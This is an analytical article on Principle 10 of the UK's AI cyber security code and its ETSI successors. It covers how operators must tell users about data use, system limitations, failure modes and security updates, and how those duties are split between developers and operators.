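# Communicating AI security and data use to end-users and affected entities under the UK's AI cyber security code

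## The UK code and the groups it names

The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is a voluntary set of security rules for organisations that build or run artificial intelligence systems. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 31 January 2025. The Code has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, each divided into numbered provisions. Most provisions concern engineering and internal management. Principle 10 sets out five duties concerning people outside the engineering team, both those who use an AI system and those who have never used it but may be affected by an attack on it.

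- The organisation that runs an AI system must tell users where and how it will use, access and store their data (provision 10.1).
- It must give users accessible guidance on using, managing, integrating and configuring the system (10.2).
- That guidance must cover appropriate use, and must point out the system's limitations and its potential failure modes, meaning the known ways in which it goes wrong (10.2.1).
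- The organisation must tell users about security updates without waiting for them to ask, and explain the updates clearly (10.2.2).
- During and after a cyber security incident, both the organisation that built the system and the one that runs it should help users and other affected people to limit the damage, under a process that they have written down and agreed in their contracts with users (10.3).

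If an outside company built the system, that company must give the operator the information it needs for 10.1 and 10.2.

### From guidelines to European standard

Much of this wording is older than the Code. On 27 November 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which it had written with its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, according to NCSC's announcement that day, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. Principle 10 comes from a two-sentence passage in the guidelines under the heading "Make it easy for users to do the right things". In it, NCSC advises providers to give users guidance on appropriate use, limitations and failure modes, and to be open about which parts of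 security users are responsible for and what might happen to their data, with the bracketed example "if it is used for model retraining, or reviewed by employees or partners". DSIT copied both sentences into its draft almost word for word, and every later revision has kept the bracketed example unchanged.

NCSC argued that providers should do most of the work because users seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks of an AI system. It said the provider should take responsibility for users' security, and inform and advise them about any risks it cannot remove. DSIT later used similar reasoning when it decided against separate guidance for consumers, saying that the burden of staying safe should not fall on them in the first instance. This helps to explain why Principle 10 is a small part of a long Code. However, users who cannot judge a risk may not get much from a notice about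 it.

DSIT sought comments on its own draft code, which had 12 principles, from 15 May to 9 August 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. In a footnote to Principle 10, DSIT credited the NCSC passages on users and on incident procedures, and a principle on communication with customers from its separate code for software vendors. In the final Code, DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on the end of a system's life. It also moved most of the duty to inform from a system's builder to its operator, and added "Affected Entities" to the title of Principle 10.

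DSIT intended the Code from the start to be the basis for an international standard. In its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), it said it chose the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI published its version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). After a three-month approval procedure, it adopted nearly the same text under the same title as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards, which makes the text a national standard but not law.

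The provisions of Principle 10 are the same in the Code and in both ETSI texts, apart from their numbers (10.1 became 5.3.1-1, and so on). ETSI copied the Code so closely that its definition of an End-user still refers to "the voluntary Code", even though the document is no longer that code.

### Who is who

DSIT assigns duties by role. Suppose, for example, that a housing association puts a chatbot on its website so that tenants can report a broken boiler.

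The software firm that built the chatbot, or adapted an existing model for it, is the Developer. The housing association is the System Operator because it deploys the system within its own infrastructure. A contractor that deploys AI systems for other organisations is also a System Operator. Tenants who message the chatbot and association employees who use it at work are End-users. A Data Custodian controls permissions for the system's data, maintains the data's integrity or sets policies for its use. The housing association would be the custodian of the tenancy records, but a system can have several custodians because some of its data may come from public databases or other sources. The fifth group, Affected entities, includes people and technologies that need not interact with the system.

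So one organisation can hold several roles, as the housing association does. It would take on a third if it trained the model further on its own repair records, because DSIT widened the definition of Developer after the consultation to include anyone who adapts a model. DSIT's table of common cases is less careful than its definitions. It lists an organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use as "likely" to be a Developer and doesn't mention the operator role, but under the definitions a business that creates and deploys a model is both a Developer and a System Operator. The definitions must be the better guide, because nearly all of Principle 10 falls on System Operators, and a firm that was only a Developer of its in-house system would not have to explain to its staff what happens to their data. Companies that only sell models, without developing or deploying them, are probably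 outside the Code, as are academics whose systems are never used outside the laboratory.

The draft Code called the Data Custodian a "data controller". Many respondents objected because that term already has a meaning in data protection law. Under the UK GDPR, the country's main statute on personal data, a controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process such data. DSIT changed the name, so the roles in the Code do not correspond to those in data protection law, and an organisation has to work out its position under each separately. ETSI did slightly more to match its roles to those in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. A Developer can be a "provider" under that Act, and a System Operator can be a "deployer", and also a provider if it changes the system.

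The position of End-users also changed. In the draft, DSIT said they were not expected or required to implement the Code. The final version omits that sentence, and provision 5.4 now lists End-users among those who "shall" protect sensitive data against unauthorised access. The Code still treats them mainly as recipients of what others must provide.

### Requirements in a voluntary code

In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, in line with the usage of standards bodies. The Code is voluntary, but DSIT explained in the consultation response that an organisation that sets out to follow it is expected to meet at least every "shall" provision.

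There is no penalty for failing to follow the Code. DSIT considered consulting on regulation and creating a certification scheme, but put both aside until there was more international agreement on what the baseline should be. ETSI has since produced a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system conforms to the standard, so a buyer who doubts a supplier's claim has a method for checking it. Contracts may matter more than policy. Under provision 2.7, an organisation that works with an outside provider shall carry out due diligence on it and should ensure that the provider follows the Code, so a small AI company could easily first encounter the Code as a condition in a customer's tender.

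Principle 10 makes all the duties to inform requirements ("shall"), but the duty to help after an incident is only a recommendation ("should"). In the draft, guidance on using the system was also a recommendation. DSIT made it a requirement after respondents asked for that, but left incident support as a recommendation. An organisation can therefore meet every requirement in Principle 10 without helping its users after an attack.

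### Attacks on AI, not harm from AI

The Code covers the security of AI systems against attack. It does not cover other harms that AI systems cause, or the use of AI to carry out cyber attacks. The attacks DSIT had in mind include data poisoning, where an attacker adds malicious material to a model's training data, and indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will later read. Respondents asked for provisions on ethics, bias and safety, but DSIT declined because other parts of the department dealt with those subjects.

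Under this limit, the Code applies if an attacker tricks the chatbot in the example into revealing tenants' addresses. If the chatbot invents a repairs policy without an attacker's involvement, a tenant may be just as badly off, but DSIT did not write the Code to solve that kind of problem. Provision 10.2.1 fits awkwardly with this limit because its wording isn't restricted to security, and many of a chatbot's failure modes need no attacker.

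Evidence of actual attacks was fairly thin when DSIT made its case in 2024, and its argument relied more on known weaknesses than on a record of damage. A risk assessment it commissioned listed 22 attacks on AI technologies, but only a few were real incidents; the others were demonstrations by researchers.

### Support for the Code, and the need for it

DSIT received 123 responses to the call for views, 68% of them from organisations, and many came from trade bodies that spoke for their members. Of the 101 who answered on Principle 10, 87% supported including it in the Code and 7% were against. This is probably weak evidence of what they thought of the wording, because the question was only whether the principle belonged in the Code, and support for every principle fell between 83% and 90%. Of those who said yes, 48 added comments, and the frequent themes were new provisions and changes to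 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3.2. DSIT rewrote 10.1 because respondents had understood its purpose in different ways.

The stakeholder groups were more contentious. Of 109 respondents, 62% accepted the groups in the draft and 29% did not. Both sides most often asked for more groups, which is how Affected entities came to be added. Of 107 respondents, 45% thought the draft contained enough detail, 32% did not, and the rest did not know. DSIT called the 45% a majority, although it was less than half. The questionnaire let respondents identify themselves as consumer organisations, but the published results include no count of them, so it is hard to tell how far respondents spoke for the people whom Principle 10 is supposed to inform.

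The case that businesses needed to be told about AI security is somewhat stronger. IFF Research, a survey company, questioned 350 UK businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it, and DSIT published the results with the draft. It found that 47% had no security practices specifically for AI, and another 13% were unsure whether they did. When asked about the companies that supply AI, 39% did not expect particular security features from them and 33% did not know. Under the Code, many such businesses would be System Operators and would have to explain a system to their staff and customers when they had hardly thought about its security themselves. DSIT noted that the survey covered seven sectors and does not represent British business as a whole. The survey is also more than two years old, and practice may well have changed since.

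To help such organisations, DSIT commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, and published it with the Code on the page *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). ETSI's counterpart, the technical report TR 104 128, gives examples of how to carry out the provisions.

### Where things stand in late 2026

In the call for views, DSIT said it intended to monitor uptake of the Code and evaluate its effects. Nearly two years after publication, there seems to be no published evaluation and no public count of the organisations that follow the Code.

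The government has measured the supply of security services. A 2025 study identified 66 providers of AI security, and a 2026 study identified 111, according to the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*. *New DSIT survey on AI and software cyber security* describes another survey of security businesses, which closed on 23 January 2026 and covered how their services support the codes and the ETSI standard. The number of providers may have grown because more organisations are trying to meet the Code, or equally because organisations that have never heard of it fear attacks. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

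DSIT promised to update the Code to mirror the ETSI standard, but as of May 2026 the official page showed no change since the day of publication. This makes little difference for Principle 10, because its provisions already match those in the standard.

The Code remains voluntary, as *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers by Long, Blythe and colleagues (2026), notes, and binding rules come from elsewhere. When a parliamentary question in February 2026 raised the law on AI-related cyber threats, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, pointed to existing rules that already apply to AI systems, including data protection (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). New law may follow. *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* (2026), a comment on a different voluntary scheme from the defence think tank RUSI, describes the usual British sequence as consultation and research,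 a code of practice, a voluntary pledge, and then regulation. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI security incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation to come later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government understand how such incidents happen and prevent a repeat, a separate purpose from informing an operator's users.

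## What end-users must be told

An operator that follows the Code must tell its users what happens to their data, what the system does badly, and when it changes. DSIT set no length or format for these notices and gave only one example of their content, so each operator must decide how much detail is enough.

### Data: used, accessed and stored

Under provision 10.1, users must be told "where and how their data will be used, accessed and stored". Use is what the organisation does with the data, such as answering a question, compiling statistics or retraining a model. Access is who can see the data, including staff and outside firms. Storage is where the data is kept and in what form. These can vary independently. A company may keep chats for years without training on them, or it may train on chats and then delete them, in which case the model can still hold traces of their contents. The Code's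 bracketed example covers use (retraining) and access (review by employees or partners), but not storage.

"Where" applies to the use of data as well as its storage. The housing association from the earlier example might store its tenants' chats in London but send every message abroad for the model to process, in which case a notice that mentioned only London would be incomplete.

The wording is firmer than it was. In the draft, DSIT required openness about how data "might be used, accessed or stored". In the final version "might" became "will" and "or" became "and". That should rule out a sentence found in a great many privacy policies: "We may use your data to improve our services." A tenant who reads it can't tell whether the use happens at all, what "improve" involves, who reads the messages or where they go. A version that meets 10.1 might run as follows (the details are invented):

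> We keep your messages and photos for 12 months on servers in London. To write a reply, the assistant sends your message to a data centre in Ireland, which deletes it within a day. Our repairs team reads your messages to book the work. After we remove names and addresses, staff at the firm that built the assistant read roughly one in a hundred conversations to check its answers. The firm uses only those conversations to retrain the assistant.

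This is longer than the vague sentence but still under 90 words. Where something depends on what the user does, the operator can state the condition ("if you press 'report a problem', a member of staff will read the conversation") instead of using "may". Stating the 12 months probably goes beyond the provision, which doesn't mention duration, though "how" data is stored could be read to include it. Provision 10.1 requires the operator to tell tenants about the retraining, but not to let them refuse it.

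The draft provision would have required Developers to state which aspects of security the user was responsible for. The final 10.1 omits this requirement, even though End-users now have a security duty of their own under 5.4. An operator could still explain the user's responsibilities in its general guidance.

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) offers example measures for each provision. For 10.1, it recommends an overview that specifies whether data is used for retraining, shared with third parties or reviewed by employees. The operator should also log each processing activity and assess whether any new purpose is compatible with the old ones. The guide says operators should ensure users understand all potential uses of their data, which requires much more than conveying them. Its worked examples are less demanding. They give identical text for a fraud detection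 system and a commercial language model, and in both cases the explanation goes into the end-user agreement and the privacy policy.

### What data protection law already requires

Article 13 of the UK GDPR already obliges organisations to explain themselves when they collect personal data from someone. It overlaps heavily with 10.1.

| | Provision 10.1 | Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Any data belonging to the user, such as a firm's confidential documents | Personal data only |
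| Use | How the operator will use the data | Purposes and legal basis |
| Access | Who will see the data, with employees as an example | Recipients, or categories of recipients |
| Place | Where the data will be | Transfers abroad and the safeguards for them |
| Duration | Not mentioned | Retention period, or the criteria for setting it |
| Rights | Not mentioned | Access, erasure, objection, complaint and others |
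| Timing | Not mentioned | At collection, and again before any new purpose |
| Penalty | None | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For an ordinary consumer chatbot, the Code adds fairly little to the law, which goes further on duration, rights and timing. The Code's clearest addition is that it covers business data. An accountant who pastes a client company's unpublished results into an AI system may disclose no personal data, so Article 13 may not apply, but provision 10.1 does.

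The Code expressly mentions review by employees, which data protection law may not require a company to disclose. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Pankki S* that employees who handle data on their employer's instructions are not "recipients". British courts can take that ruling into account but don't have to follow it. If they followed it, a company could list every recipient without mentioning that its own staff read the chats, although the law's general duty of transparency might still require it to tell users.

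DSIT deliberately kept the two regimes apart. It removed a provision on data protection impact assessments from the draft code after respondents objected to data protection requirements in that principle. A notice that satisfies 10.1 could therefore easily breach Article 13 by leaving out the legal basis or the right to complain.

### What AI companies tell their users

Existing notices suggest that companies often don't provide the information 10.1 calls for. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of six leading American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They coded each company's documents using a scheme based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. The policies often lacked essential information about the companies' data practices. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats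 by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely.

The researchers read policies but did not inspect systems, which is why they qualify so many findings with the word "appear". This is relevant to 10.1 because if specialists with a coding scheme can't establish from a company's documents whether it trains on children's chats, the company has hardly conveyed this to its users. However, the study covers American policies from 2025, and the versions for British users may differ.

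Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, gave users a more specific notice on 28 August 2025. It announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would train models on the chats and coding sessions of consumers who allowed it. It would keep those users' data for five years, compared with 30 days for people who declined. Existing users had until 28 September to choose, and Anthropic later extended the deadline to 8 October.

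This explains use and duration far better than "improve our services" does. But the pop-up that existing users saw had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch already set to allow training, so anyone who clicked through without reading agreed to training. Provision 10.1 doesn't address that problem because it covers what an operator tells people, and an operator can give accurate information on a screen designed to hurry them past the choice. Anthropic also did more than 10.1 requires by offering users a choice.

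### Limitations, failures and prohibited uses

Draft provision 10.2 covered guidance on how to use, manage, integrate and configure a system "securely". The final text omits that word, so the guidance is no longer confined to security. It also strengthens both 10.2 and 10.2.1, which covers appropriate use, limitations and failure modes, from "should" to "shall".

A limitation is something the system can't do, or does poorly, even when it works as intended. For example, the repairs chatbot might have no access to the appointments diary. That could lead to a failure mode in which the chatbot makes up a date when someone asks when the plumber is coming. Advice on appropriate use should follow from these facts. Here, the advice would be to report repairs through the chatbot but trust only appointments confirmed by text message.

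Many AI products carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information." This is true but nearly useless to a tenant, who doesn't know which answers are likely to be wrong and has no obvious way to check them. A better notice would name the error and tell the tenant what to do about it: "The assistant can report a repair but cannot see our diary. It sometimes gives appointment dates that nobody has booked. Wait for our text message before you take time off work. If you smell gas, do not use the assistant; phone the gas emergency line."

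ETSI's examples vary in quality. For a chatbot, it suggests telling users that the system can struggle with complex or ambiguous queries and that they should turn to a human in critical cases. That is only slightly better than "AI can make mistakes", because people seldom think of their own question as ambiguous. Its example of a specialised legal model is more useful, because users would learn that the model is good at legal queries and poor on subjects such as finance. For the general guidance under 10.2, the chatbot example is internal documentation on encryption, access control and the handling of passwords and keys. An IT department needs that, but a tenant or a housing officer would get nothing from it, so one document will rarely suit all of them.

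Two provisions outside Principle 10 also oblige operators to disclose weaknesses. Under 3.2, if a Developer can't resolve a security threat, the operator must tell End-users about it. Under 7.2.2, an operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must share its written justification with End-users. In ETSI's example, a company picks a fraud detection model from a public library because it raises the fewest false alarms, although nobody can supply documentation for it. The company gives its users a document explaining the choice, the reasons for it and the precautions taken. The Code doesn't address the risk that a detailed description of an unfixed weakness, sent under 3.2 to every user of a public chatbot, will also reach people who want to exploit it.

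Under 4.5, Developers and operators "should" make End-users aware of prohibited uses. This is only a recommendation, so an operator can meet every requirement without listing any. It is hard to see why explaining appropriate use is a requirement when a user could do more damage by getting prohibited use wrong. ETSI still gives a good example of a warning. A chatbot that summarises documents should warn staff at the start of each conversation not to upload classified files, and explain that the model might memorise and leak them.

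### Do warnings change what people do?

DSIT's draft provision 4.5 recommended openness about a system's limitations "to protect against overreliance", meaning that people trust a system more than its performance justifies. The final Code omits the provision and the word "overreliance". DSIT reported that respondents had misread the wider principle or found it burdensome, but did not explain this deletion. The most likely explanation is duplication, because provision 10.2.1 covers the same limitations and failure modes. The Code no longer states the aim of preventing overreliance, though ETSI's guide still lists reliance on AI for unsuitable tasks as a risk. An operator now complies by publishing the limitations, even if this doesn't reduce overreliance.

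In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people two hard tasks, answering logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimating quantities from images. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. The researchers tested three ways of presenting the advice meant to improve people's judgement, including a disclaimer about relying on it. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at telling when to follow the advice. In some settings, people grew more confident after choosing wrongly.

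A general warning probably makes people more suspicious of good and bad answers alike. That might be acceptable for a repairs chatbot, but it could leave users worse off if the system is right far more often than they are. The experiment doesn't show whether a specific notice, like the one about invented appointment dates, would do better, because participants had no information about the model's particular weaknesses. I expect it would, because people would know which answers to doubt.

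### Updates, and the opt-out that disappeared

Provision 10.2.2 requires notice of security updates, but the notice can come after the update. Under 7.4, the operator must tell users before it updates a model for any reason. DSIT added 7.4 after the consultation and numbered it 7.5 in its consultation response.

ETSI illustrates 10.2.2 with a hiring chatbot that stops accepting Word documents to block certain attacks, and an email function that the operator switches off after attackers abuse it. In both cases users would see that something had stopped working, and the notice explains why. ETSI also suggests a changelog or an update page for a commercial language model. Users have to check such a page themselves, so on its own it hardly counts as informing them proactively.

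For provision 7.4, ETSI recommends giving users at least a month's notice and a preview version they can test for at least a month. This suits a business that has built its own product on the model. The provision itself sets no minimum, so an email an hour beforehand would comply. Operators need some flexibility because they can't wait a month to replace a model that is under attack.

The duty applies only to models. An operator can also change a chatbot's behaviour considerably by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, but no provision requires advance notice of this. Under provision 8.3, Developers "may" let End-users see a log of system prompt changes.

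The draft went further on new features. Its provision 10.3.2 required Developers to inform users of additional model functionality and "allow an opt-out option". DSIT replaced this with the duty on security updates because respondents said the draft provision would be difficult to implement for open-source systems. That is a real difficulty for Developers, who may not know who has downloaded their model and can't switch off a feature on those people's computers. But DSIT also moved these duties to System Operators, who usually know their users and control what they see. A housing association that runs an open-source model could announce a new feature and let users turn it off as easily as one that rents a commercial model. DSIT could have kept the opt-out for operators, perhaps with an exception where a feature can't be separated from the rest of the system.

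If the association lets its chatbot read tenancy files, 10.1 of the final Code requires it to describe the new use of data. The draft would have let a tenant decline, but the final Code does not require the association to offer that choice.

### What "accessible" means, and who could check

Neither the Code nor the ETSI standard defines "accessible", which appears in 10.1, 10.2, 10.2.2 and 7.4. The word could mean that people with disabilities can use the notice, or that ordinary readers can find and understand it.

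The guides mostly use "accessible" to mean usable by people with impairments. ETSI repeatedly recommends an accessible PDF or a page that complies with version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes WCAG as guidelines for making web content more accessible to people with impairments. Both guides also suggest alerts that work with screen readers. These measures are worthwhile, but a page can comply with WCAG at the levels organisations usually aim for and still be very hard to read. WCAG covers reading level only in its strictest tier, AAA, and the guides don't specify a tier.

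The draft of provision 10.1 required Developers to be "transparent" about data, whereas the final version requires operators to convey the facts "in an accessible way". Provision 10.2.2 requires explanations to be clear as well as accessible, which suggests that the two words mean different things, and 10.1 uses only "accessible". On a strict reading, a long and obscure privacy policy would satisfy 10.1 if it were in an accessible PDF. Article 12 of the UK GDPR closes this gap for personal data by requiring information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

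Sotiropoulos left out how to verify conformity, reasoning that standards bodies have their own process for that. ETSI assigned verification to TS 104 216, which Wired-Gov described in January 2026 as still in development. An assessor can readily check some of the provisions. For 7.4, the assessor can compare the date of a notice with the date of the update. For 10.1, the assessor can compare the notice with supplier contracts, storage settings and access records, and for 10.2.1 with the operator's own test results, to see whether the operator left out a failure it knew about. Missing information on prohibited uses would not count as non-conformity, because 4.5 is only a recommendation.

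Accessibility specialists can test a page against WCAG, partly with software, but checking whether people understand it needs a different test. The housing association could show its notice to 20 tenants, including some who speak English as a second language, and ask them whether anyone outside the association can read their messages. If most of them get it wrong, the notice has failed to inform them, even if the page meets WCAG. Such a test would cost very little, but the Code does not require one.

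### If nobody reads the notices

The obvious objection is that people ignore notices. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part. The study is old and concerns licences, but there is little reason to think people read AI privacy policies more carefully.

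Notices can be useful even when few customers read them, because professionals read them too. King and colleagues could compare six companies because the companies had published policies, and journalists reported Anthropic's new terms as soon as they appeared. A business customer's lawyers may read a supplier's notice line by line before signing. This is a stronger argument for notices than the traditional one, that a few careful customers can discipline a company on behalf of everyone else, because one or two in 1,000 is probably too few to do that. A regulator or court can also test a specific statement such as "we do not train on your messages", but a vague one such as "we may use your data to improve our services" can almost never turn out to be false.

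This reply works best for large companies. Researchers are unlikely to study the privacy notice of a housing association's repairs chatbot, so its tenants depend much more on being told what they need to know when they need it. ETSI's warning at the start of a conversation is a better model for them than its downloadable PDF. The association could state beside the upload button who will see the photo, and beside an appointment date whether anyone has confirmed it, so that tenants learn this while they can still act on it.

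## Which organisation must do the telling

The duty to inform End-users moved from Developers to System Operators, most clearly in provision 10.1. The draft required Developers to inform End-users directly, "where possible". The final version gives that duty to System Operators, and external Developers supply them with the information.

DSIT rerouted three other duties in the same way:

- In the draft, word of a threat that the Developer could not resolve went to operators and End-users together. Under the final 3.2 it goes to operators, who must pass it on.
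- Developers would have notified both groups of security updates. Under 11.1 they notify operators, who deliver the updates to End-users.
- A Developer that used a poorly documented component had to be prepared to explain why, if required. The final 7.2.2 puts this on the operator, who must share the explanation unasked.

The confusion among respondents that DSIT gave as its reason for rewriting 10.1 does not explain why it preferred the operator.

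The best argument for making the operator responsible is that it knows its own deployment. A Developer can describe what happens on its own servers, but it can't know that a shop copies every chat into a customer database. It usually can't contact the shop's customers either, which is presumably why the draft said "where possible". The argument for making the Developer responsible is that it knows the model and could write one accurate statement for thousands of operators. Each operator must now paraphrase what it was told, and some will do it badly. The final arrangement seems right for data use, where many of the facts depend on the operator's deployment. It is weaker for flaws in the model, because the operator often repeats something it cannot check.

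### A retailer's chatbot, step by step

One scenario in Sotiropoulos's guide is a small retailer that builds a shopping assistant on another company's language model to recommend products and track orders. The retailer is both the assistant's Developer and its System Operator, the model company is an external Developer, and the customers are End-users. The details below are invented unless attributed to the guide.

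Suppose the model company keeps each chat message for 30 days to detect abuse and does not train on it. Under 10.1 it must tell the retailer so. The retailer also keeps its own logs. Sotiropoulos advises chatbot operators to log details such as times and session numbers, and to avoid keeping full messages unless they are anonymised or needed for troubleshooting; his example retention period is one year. The retailer must tell customers about both its own logs and the model company's copy, because 10.1 covers their data wherever it goes.

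The assistant has a known weakness because it reads product reviews, and an attacker could hide instructions in one. The model company can make this attack harder but can't rule it out. Under 3.2, the model company must warn the retailer, which can then work out what an attack would do on its own site and perhaps keep order details away from the assistant while it reads reviews. The retailer must still tell customers about the threat. Its notice should cover the risk, the possible effects and what to do, such as ignoring any request for payment in the chat. This notice is probably the hardest of these messages to write, but the guide doesn't give an example of an operator warning consumers. Its examples for 3.2 include alerts to operators and public technical documentation.

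If the model is poorly documented, provision 7.2.2 adds another notice. In Sotiropoulos's example, a company chooses a poorly documented model service because it handles more languages well, and justifies the choice with benchmark results. The company tests the service with hostile inputs and limits how fast anyone can send requests. It then gives users a summary of the risks and safeguards, with instructions for reporting odd behaviour.

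Finally, the model company fixes a flaw and notifies the retailer under 11.1. The retailer must then "deliver" the patch to End-users. "Deliver" suits software on a customer's own device, but someone using a chat window has nothing to install, so the retailer presumably complies by putting the corrected version into service. The retailer must also explain the change, under 10.2.2.

The duty to give advance notice is less certain. Under 7.4, operators must communicate "their intention to update models", but if the model company changes a hosted model on its own schedule, the retailer has no intention of its own to communicate. The model company arguably owes the retailer notice, because it operates the hosted service and Sotiropoulos treats businesses that buy access to a model as End-users of the company that sells it. But on a literal reading of 7.4, nobody has to warn the retailer's customers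 beforehand in that case.

### Where the chain breaks

Provision 10.1 has no exception for an operator that doesn't know the answer. If the model company doesn't tell the retailer how long it keeps messages, the retailer can honestly tell customers so, but they still won't have the information that 10.1 entitles them to.

The retailer's main remedy is to switch to another provider. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a chatbot's developers ask their model provider for contract terms on encryption, retention and logging, and a ban on retraining with customer data. The provider refuses, so they move to one that accepts. This works if a suitable rival exists and the buyer can afford to switch. A small shop will more often have to accept the provider's standard terms.

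The Code is also inconsistent about what a Developer must share. Under 10.2 an external Developer "shall" provide all necessary information, but under 8.1 it only "should" share the system documentation in which it is meant to record limitations and failure modes. DSIT made this a recommendation because of the complexities some Developers might face. A Developer can therefore withhold the documentation but must still give the operator any necessary information in it, and the Code doesn't settle who decides what is necessary. If the operator receives too little, the model is arguably not well documented, and 7.2 applies. The retailer must then justify its choice of model to customers, which gives it a reason to press the supplier for more information.

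There is no remedy for the opposite failure, where the model company supplies all the information and the retailer publishes none of it. The model company has done its part under 10.1, but customers have still not been told. The draft at least gave the Developer a duty to contact them directly where it could.

With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, there may be no supplier to ask. Explaining data use becomes simpler, because a retailer that runs the model on its own servers needn't send messages to the developer. Telling people about flaws and patches becomes harder, because releasing a corrected version doesn't update old copies, and the developer may not know who has them. Sotiropoulos suggests release notes, mailing lists and community forums, but these reach only operators who follow them.

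DSIT's draft required Developers who couldn't provide an update to have a way of escalating the problem to the wider community, and suggested public bulletins. The final 11.1.1 requires "mechanisms and contingency plans" to mitigate the risk and doesn't mention the community. DSIT described the change as a clarification, but it removed the duty best suited to open-weight models, since a public bulletin is one of the few ways to reach users the Developer doesn't know.

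A retailer with nobody to ask has to establish the facts itself, and 7.3 requires it to re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use. In Sotiropoulos's version of the fraud detection example, the company scans its undocumented model for hidden attacks, tries it first on low-risk cases, and contracts former members of the team that built it to help with testing, a process few shops could manage.

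Responsibility is usually easy to assign when users deal directly with the Developer. A company that offers its own chatbot on its own servers is both Developer and System Operator, so it must inform users itself.

The code leaves two gaps. First, when someone downloads an open-weight model to a personal laptop, no organisation has deployed it, so there is no System Operator and nobody owes that person a notice under 10.1, 10.2 or 3.2. This matters little for data that stays on the laptop, but more for the model's weaknesses. Second, Developers can be individuals, but System Operators can only be businesses or organisations, so a hobbyist who puts a chatbot online for thousands of strangers owes them none of these notices. Under the draft, a hobbyist who had built the system would have owed them some.

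### The user's own share

DSIT dropped the draft's statement of user responsibilities and named End-users in 5.4. This gave users a duty to protect sensitive data without specifically requiring anyone to explain what that involves.

DSIT explained little. It said it had created the Affected entities group in response to feedback that some End-users have clear responsibilities which needed highlighting. But Affected entities need not use the system, so adding them does not clarify End-users' responsibilities. The draft had assigned the duty in 5.4 to "all responsible stakeholders". DSIT said only that it had kept this important requirement, without mentioning that End-users now appeared in it.

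It is hard to see what a shopper must do under 5.4. The examples of sensitive data are training and test data, which shoppers never see, and the guide's measures are encryption, access controls and monitoring. The duty makes more sense for the retailer's staff, who could share a password or paste a confidential file into the chat. But the definition of End-users includes consumers, and 5.4 does not distinguish between them and employees.

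Shoppers don't claim to follow a code for AI security, so there is probably no direct effect on them. But after a leak, an operator could cite 5.4 to blame the customer. There is a case for dropping the statement of responsibilities, because an operator could have used it to push work onto people badly placed to do it. It would have been better to keep the statement and limit it to things a user controls, such as not typing card numbers into the chat.

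### Warning users without helping attackers

One objection to a notice under 3.2 is that it also informs attackers. The standard answer in software security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and the details are published afterwards. Under 6.4, Developers and operators must publish a clear policy on vulnerability disclosure. Sotiropoulos recommends that the policy include deadlines for acknowledging and resolving reports, and suggests that a small developer of an open model promise a response within 48 hours.

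This practice answers much of the objection. Provision 3.2 covers only threats that Developers cannot resolve, so a flaw with a patch on the way can stay private until the patch is out. A permanent weakness has no patch to wait for, and keeping it secret often gives little protection. Attackers already know about hidden instructions, for example, which DSIT names in the Code's introduction. The operator also has some choice over how much detail to give, because the Code requires the warning but only recommends the "detailed descriptions". A retailer can warn customers that a review might mislead the assistant without publishing a working example.

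The answer is weaker for a flaw that affects only one system. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an outdated chatbot tied to an old customer database that the company cannot update. The company relies on request limits and extra logging instead. Notifying every customer would mark the company as a target, but saying nothing would breach 3.2, which has no exception for this case and no reference to 6.4. The operator could tell customers how to protect themselves without naming the faulty component. If customers can do nothing to protect themselves, the operator should probably disconnect the chatbot from the database.

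### The same companies under data protection law and the EU AI Act

The parties in the retailer example have different roles under each regime. The last column assumes that the retailer also serves customers in the EU.

| | The Code | UK GDPR | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | External Developer | Processor, or controller for purposes of its own | Provider of a general-purpose model |
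| Retailer | Developer and System Operator | Controller | Provider and deployer of the chatbot |
| Customer | End-user | Data subject | Not a deployer, because personal use doesn't count |

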